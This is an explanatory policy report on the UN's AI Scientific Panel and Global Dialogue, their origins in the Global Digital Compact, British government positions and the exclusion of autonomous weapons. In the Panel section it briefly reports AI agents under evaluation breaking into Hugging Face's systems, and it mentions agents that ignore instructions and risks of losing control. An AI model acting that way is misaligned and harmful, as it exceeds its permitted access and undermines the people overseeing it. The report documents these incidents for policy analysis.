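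The government was still cautious about binding rules in June 2026. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a House of Lords exchange on 23 June in which nobody raised autonomous weapons. A peer asked when Britain would ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which it had signed nearly two years earlier, and whether it would champion binding international obligations. The minister gave no date and said that the convention was flexible and created no new human rights obligations. A bishop asked whether Britain would use the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva the following month to press for common standards on labelling the origin of online content. The minister pointed to Britain's Online Safety Act and said that such dialogues would help to spread the British approach.

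Andy Burnham, who became prime minister that summer, was more ambitious. He told the General Assembly on 22 September that Britain could be an "honest broker" and help countries agree on common rules for the most advanced AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. He planned to pursue this through the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027. Hours earlier, President Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence".

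Britain was also expanding its military work on AI. On the day of the speech, the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026) announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy in defence, and reported that the two countries had fired a torpedo from an uncrewed submarine for the first time. The announcement does not show that the vessel could choose its own targets. But it proposed no new international limits on autonomous weapons, and UNA-UK had criticised the 2021 defence review for much the same omission.

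On 30 November, nine days after the Geneva talks ended, Burnham called on all countries to accept that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives four "guardrails" that he wants in a "Manchester Compact" on AI:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly;
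- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

The principle of human control is close to what UNA-UK has sought for weapons. UNA-UK can therefore argue to ministers that a government that wants people to be able to stop a civilian system should want the same for a system that can kill, although the announcement does not mention weapons. The G20 does not offer an easy way around the problem in Geneva. Most UN members have no seat of their own in the G20, and it too works by consensus, with both the United States and Russia as members.

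## The UN's new AI bodies compared with what campaigners asked for

The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue resemble two ideas that Together First and C4UN had published before states agreed to create the new bodies. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI, so they cannot address autonomous weapons, UNA-UK's main concern. Neither has the power to regulate, and the UN's expert advisers had not asked for a regulator.

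### Seven recommendations, but no agency

The High-level Advisory Body on AI published its final report in September 2024, the month of the Summit of the Future. The body was especially concerned about who takes part in AI governance. It looked at seven initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the Bletchley declaration, and found that 118 countries had joined none of them. Britain was one of seven countries that had joined them all.

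*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, makes seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network of training centres, a global fund, a framework for training data, and an AI office in the UN Secretariat.

The experts also had to consider an international AI agency, and decided not to propose one yet. They concluded from their consultations that nobody had made the case for an agency with monitoring and enforcement powers, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They also wanted proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year.

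The experts also doubted that the International Atomic Energy Agency was a good model. Nuclear energy depends on specific materials, and governments control much of what is needed to produce it. AI is harder to define, and companies hold many of the most powerful systems. They also expected AI weapons to be cheaper to build than nuclear weapons and easier to hide.

However, they left the question open, suggesting that states might reconsider if developers seemed likely to build systems nobody could control, or if people deployed systems nobody could trace to an owner. They also admitted that a response might come too late if states waited for a threat to emerge, and wanted the panel and the dialogue to monitor for threats in the meantime.

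### What the Compact did with the advice

In the Global Digital Compact, states accepted the two cheapest recommendations and weakened or postponed the rest.

| The advisory body recommended | In the Compact, states | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A scientific panel | Committed to create one | Accepted |
| A policy dialogue twice a year | Committed to a dialogue, without saying how often | Accepted, later cut to once a year |
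| A standards exchange with a shared register | Called on standards bodies to work together | Weakened |
| A network of UN-affiliated training centres | Encouraged partnerships and the use of existing programmes | Weakened |
| A global fund for AI | Asked the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options | Deferred |
| A global framework for AI training data | Asked for a working group on data governance in general | Deferred and broadened |
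| An AI office in the Secretariat | Asked the Secretary-General to propose an office for digital matters | Deferred and broadened |

States did not reject any of the seven outright, but they left out some important details. The advisory body wanted governments to use the dialogue to tell each other about serious AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies. Neither the Compact's commitment to a dialogue nor the later resolution on how it would work mentions incidents.

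The table shows where the texts agree, but not who influenced whom. The Compact's first full draft, from April 2024, included a panel and a dialogue five months before the advisory body published its final report. The advisory body had published an interim report by then, and Guterres and many others were also making proposals.

### How the expert panel took shape

The advisory body wanted unpaid experts to publish an annual report, quarterly digests on how AI could help development, and extra reports when new risks appeared. In paragraph 56 of the Compact, states committed to a panel with "balanced geographic representation" that would assess AI's impacts, risks and opportunities. They left its size, membership and timetable to later negotiation.

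The UN General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Secretary-General proposes 40 experts after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must declare conflicts of interest. They publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, and shorter briefs when they see a need. The resolution leaves out the quarterly digests proposed earlier.

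Governments disagreed most about the Panel's independence. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Developing countries wanted governments to have some say over how the Panel runs and a larger role in nominating its members. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, but four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms.

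The Panel first met in New York on 3 March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, whereas an IPCC assessment cycle takes six or seven years. Unlike the IPCC's procedures, the AI resolution gives governments no role in approving the Panel's findings.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* mainly warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the Panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months. The Panel also found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. The co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend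 policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

The Panel soon used its power to publish briefs. During the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the Panel's assessment on 21 September. The Panel concluded that stopping these agents did not show that people could reliably control more capable ones. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but its findings are directly relevant to one of the advisory body's conditions for reconsidering an agency.

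This speed has a cost, since Oweke notes that the briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

### How the Global Dialogue works

The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alongside an existing UN event, alternating between Geneva and New York. The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, who choose the main topics. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society take part in the same plenary, where the Panel presents its report. The co-chairs write a summary afterwards, but because it is their own, it does not commit any government.

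The first session took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, co-chaired by ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives a lower figure of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, which the co-chairs discussed at an event immediately after the session. By either count, far more countries took part than signed the Bletchley declaration.

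The session produced few specifics. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence" from the co-chairs' summary:

- AI could do a great deal for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity;
- unequal access to computing power, data and skills affects which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI;
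- protecting human rights, and children in particular, matters throughout an AI system's life;
- no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Governments are unlikely to object to any of these, and none comes with a deadline or a named body to act on it. In January, New York University's Center on International Cooperation made a more ambitious suggestion in its *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), which was that the Dialogue could aim to deliver a "Global AI Governance Roadmap". The first session did not produce one, but the proposal concerned a process lasting several years. The co-chairs of the second session, in May 2027, must consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities, which could be a first step towards a roadmap.

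The preparations revealed more disagreement than the summary did. The organisers received over 1,500 written submissions in six months of consultations. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Campaigners for stricter safety rules therefore have to persuade governments that mostly came to the Dialogue for capacity-building.

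### How the requests compare with the results

The table sets the new bodies and the 2024 texts beside what Together First, C4UN and UNA-UK had asked for in public.

| Request | What states agreed | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Together First: expert panels on global risks, lighter than the IPCC | A Scientific Panel on AI, with annual reports and short briefs | Close, but for one technology |
| Together First: a forum for digital cooperation that combines functions of existing bodies | A Global Dialogue that takes over no functions from other bodies | Partial |
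| C4UN: a multi-stakeholder forum on governing AI | A Global Dialogue open to governments and others | Close |
| C4UN: universal internet access by 2030 and an end to shutdowns | A commitment to connect everyone and refrain from shutdowns | Close |
| Together First: a ban on killer robots | No ban in the Pact or the Compact | None |
| UNA-UK: treaty talks on autonomous weapons through the General Assembly | Further discussion in the existing Geneva forum | None |

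All the close matches are with coalition documents. UNA-UK does not appear to have published its own request for either AI body, so it is hard to credit UNA-UK with creating them. The advisory body also had other models for the panel, naming the IPCC and the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation as precedents. Anyone looking for a way to inform governments about AI could have started from the same examples.

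C4UN's proposal for a forum was also vaguer than what states agreed, as it did not specify how often the forum should meet or whether scientists should report to it. But C4UN wanted the forum to try to reduce AI's risks to freedoms, livelihoods and security, whereas the Assembly gave the Dialogue the milder task of discussing cooperation and sharing good practice.

### Why autonomous weapons fall outside both bodies

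The Compact covers only non-military uses of AI, but that did not settle whether the Panel and the Dialogue could ever discuss military AI. Governments tightened the restriction as they negotiated the 2025 resolution. A UN General Assembly draft from June 2025 only recalled that the Compact was non-military. By 24 June, the text described the resolution itself as focusing on non-military AI. The 17 July draft extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" (UN General Assembly), and the final version kept that wording.

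The advisory body had been less strict. It wanted the proposed AI office to focus on civilian uses, but in the same report it urged states to complete a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. It also wanted a "red line" against relying on AI to select and attack targets autonomously. The Secretary-General's experts therefore supported UNA-UK's main demand, but states kept it out of the Compact.

The Pact for the Future does cover these weapons. According to UN News (2025), it includes a call to avoid the weaponisation and misuse of constantly evolving weapons technologies. States also agreed in the Pact to advance discussions on lethal autonomous weapons "with urgency" through the existing intergovernmental process in Geneva, aiming to develop an instrument without prejudging its nature. That formula had barely changed two years later, when the Geneva review conference ended in November 2026.

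Guterres raised the subject despite the restriction, telling the first Dialogue that killer robots "must be banned by international law", Common Dreams reported. Johnson's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* describes him warning that powerful chips designed for civilian use were moving to the battlefield. In August the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross repeated their joint call for bans and restrictions, according to the Associated Press' *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (2026).

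A speech does not change the Panel's mandate, however. The Panel cannot, for example, assess how well a weapon distinguishes soldiers from civilians, although treaty negotiators could use such evidence. Its work on civilian AI agents that ignore instructions may still help the negotiators, since armies could face the same problem.

### Objections to the UN's role

Some governments think the UN is adding to an already crowded field. Britain had asked states to avoid new structures in the Compact, and the Geneva meetings gave its position some support. In the same week as the Dialogue, the ITU held its AI for Good summit and UN agencies ran a separate forum on the information society. The ITU also launched a commission of about 44 members, including heads of state and technology executives. Bengio already chairs the International AI Safety Report, which covers many of the same risks as the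 Panel's report. Oweke adds that UN agencies compete for mandates and donors' money, and sometimes lobby governments against one another.

Supporters reply that the other initiatives leave out most of the world. Guterres told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that AI's future "cannot be decided by a handful of countries" (UN India (2026)). This argument is persuasive, given that 118 countries had joined none of the seven initiatives in the advisory body's sample. Supporters also argue that the new bodies are designed to cost little, because they must rely on existing UN resources and voluntary donations. This argument is weaker, because delegates from poor countries may need travel grants to attend, and the resolution only encourages donors to pay for them.

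A more serious complaint is that the bodies only advise. The Panel may not prescribe policies, and the Dialogue has no power to decide anything. The advisory body answered that governments need a shared understanding of a problem before they will agree on rules, citing the IPCC's influence on climate talks. But climate negotiations had a treaty to build on, and AI has no global equivalent. The Panel warned that clear evidence may arrive too late for governments to act, which makes a purely advisory process look slow.

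Great-power politics may matter more than the design of the UN bodies. The United States sent a White House adviser to speak at the Dialogue, but took part only at working level. China is building a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries have signed the agreement to establish it. Tanner and colleagues report that participants at an expert discussion in July doubted the General Assembly would achieve much on AI unless the two countries cooperated on specific issues. An AI agency with legal powers would face the same obstacle and be much harder to create.

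Critics also find the UN's approach weak on human rights and corporate accountability. In the Compact, states "call on" technology companies to respect human rights, check for possible harms and offer remedies to people they have harmed. States also ask companies to help write their own accountability frameworks, but create no body to investigate companies that ignore them. At the Global Network Initiative's event after the Dialogue, participants asked for concrete commitments, including "redlines" for AI, and for more openness about who shapes the Dialogue's agenda.

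Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the definition of AI in the Panel's report leaves out the people who develop and train the systems, and that policies based on it could overlook them too. Salvaggio acknowledges that the report elsewhere blames harm mainly on decisions about design and deployment.

The Compact's defenders can point to governments' promises to make national laws on digital technology comply with human rights law and to set up effective oversight and remedies. An agreement between states cannot bind companies directly, but governments can bind them through national law. UNA-UK could therefore use these promises to press British ministers for stronger legislation. It would get little help from the UN, because the Compact relies on progress reports and a review meeting to hold governments to their promises.

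### The change of Secretary-General

Much of this work has depended on Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December 2026. His successor cannot abolish the Panel or the Dialogue, because the General Assembly created them, but could give them less attention and fewer staff. The Secretary-General has to support them from existing resources, so they must compete with the UN's other work.

The future of both bodies is also uncertain because the Assembly can decide whether to continue them when it reviews the Compact, during the session that opens in September 2027. The resolution describes the Dialogue as annual but names venues only for 2026 and 2027. Participants in the July discussion took this to mean the Dialogue had a mandate to meet only once more.

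At the first Dialogue, in July 2026, Guterres asked states for more than they had accepted in the Compact. He called for worldwide controls on AI and said any future agreement must put safety first, Johnson reports. He also proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge and urged that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030, according to Tanner and colleagues. His successor will decide how hard to push for these proposals.
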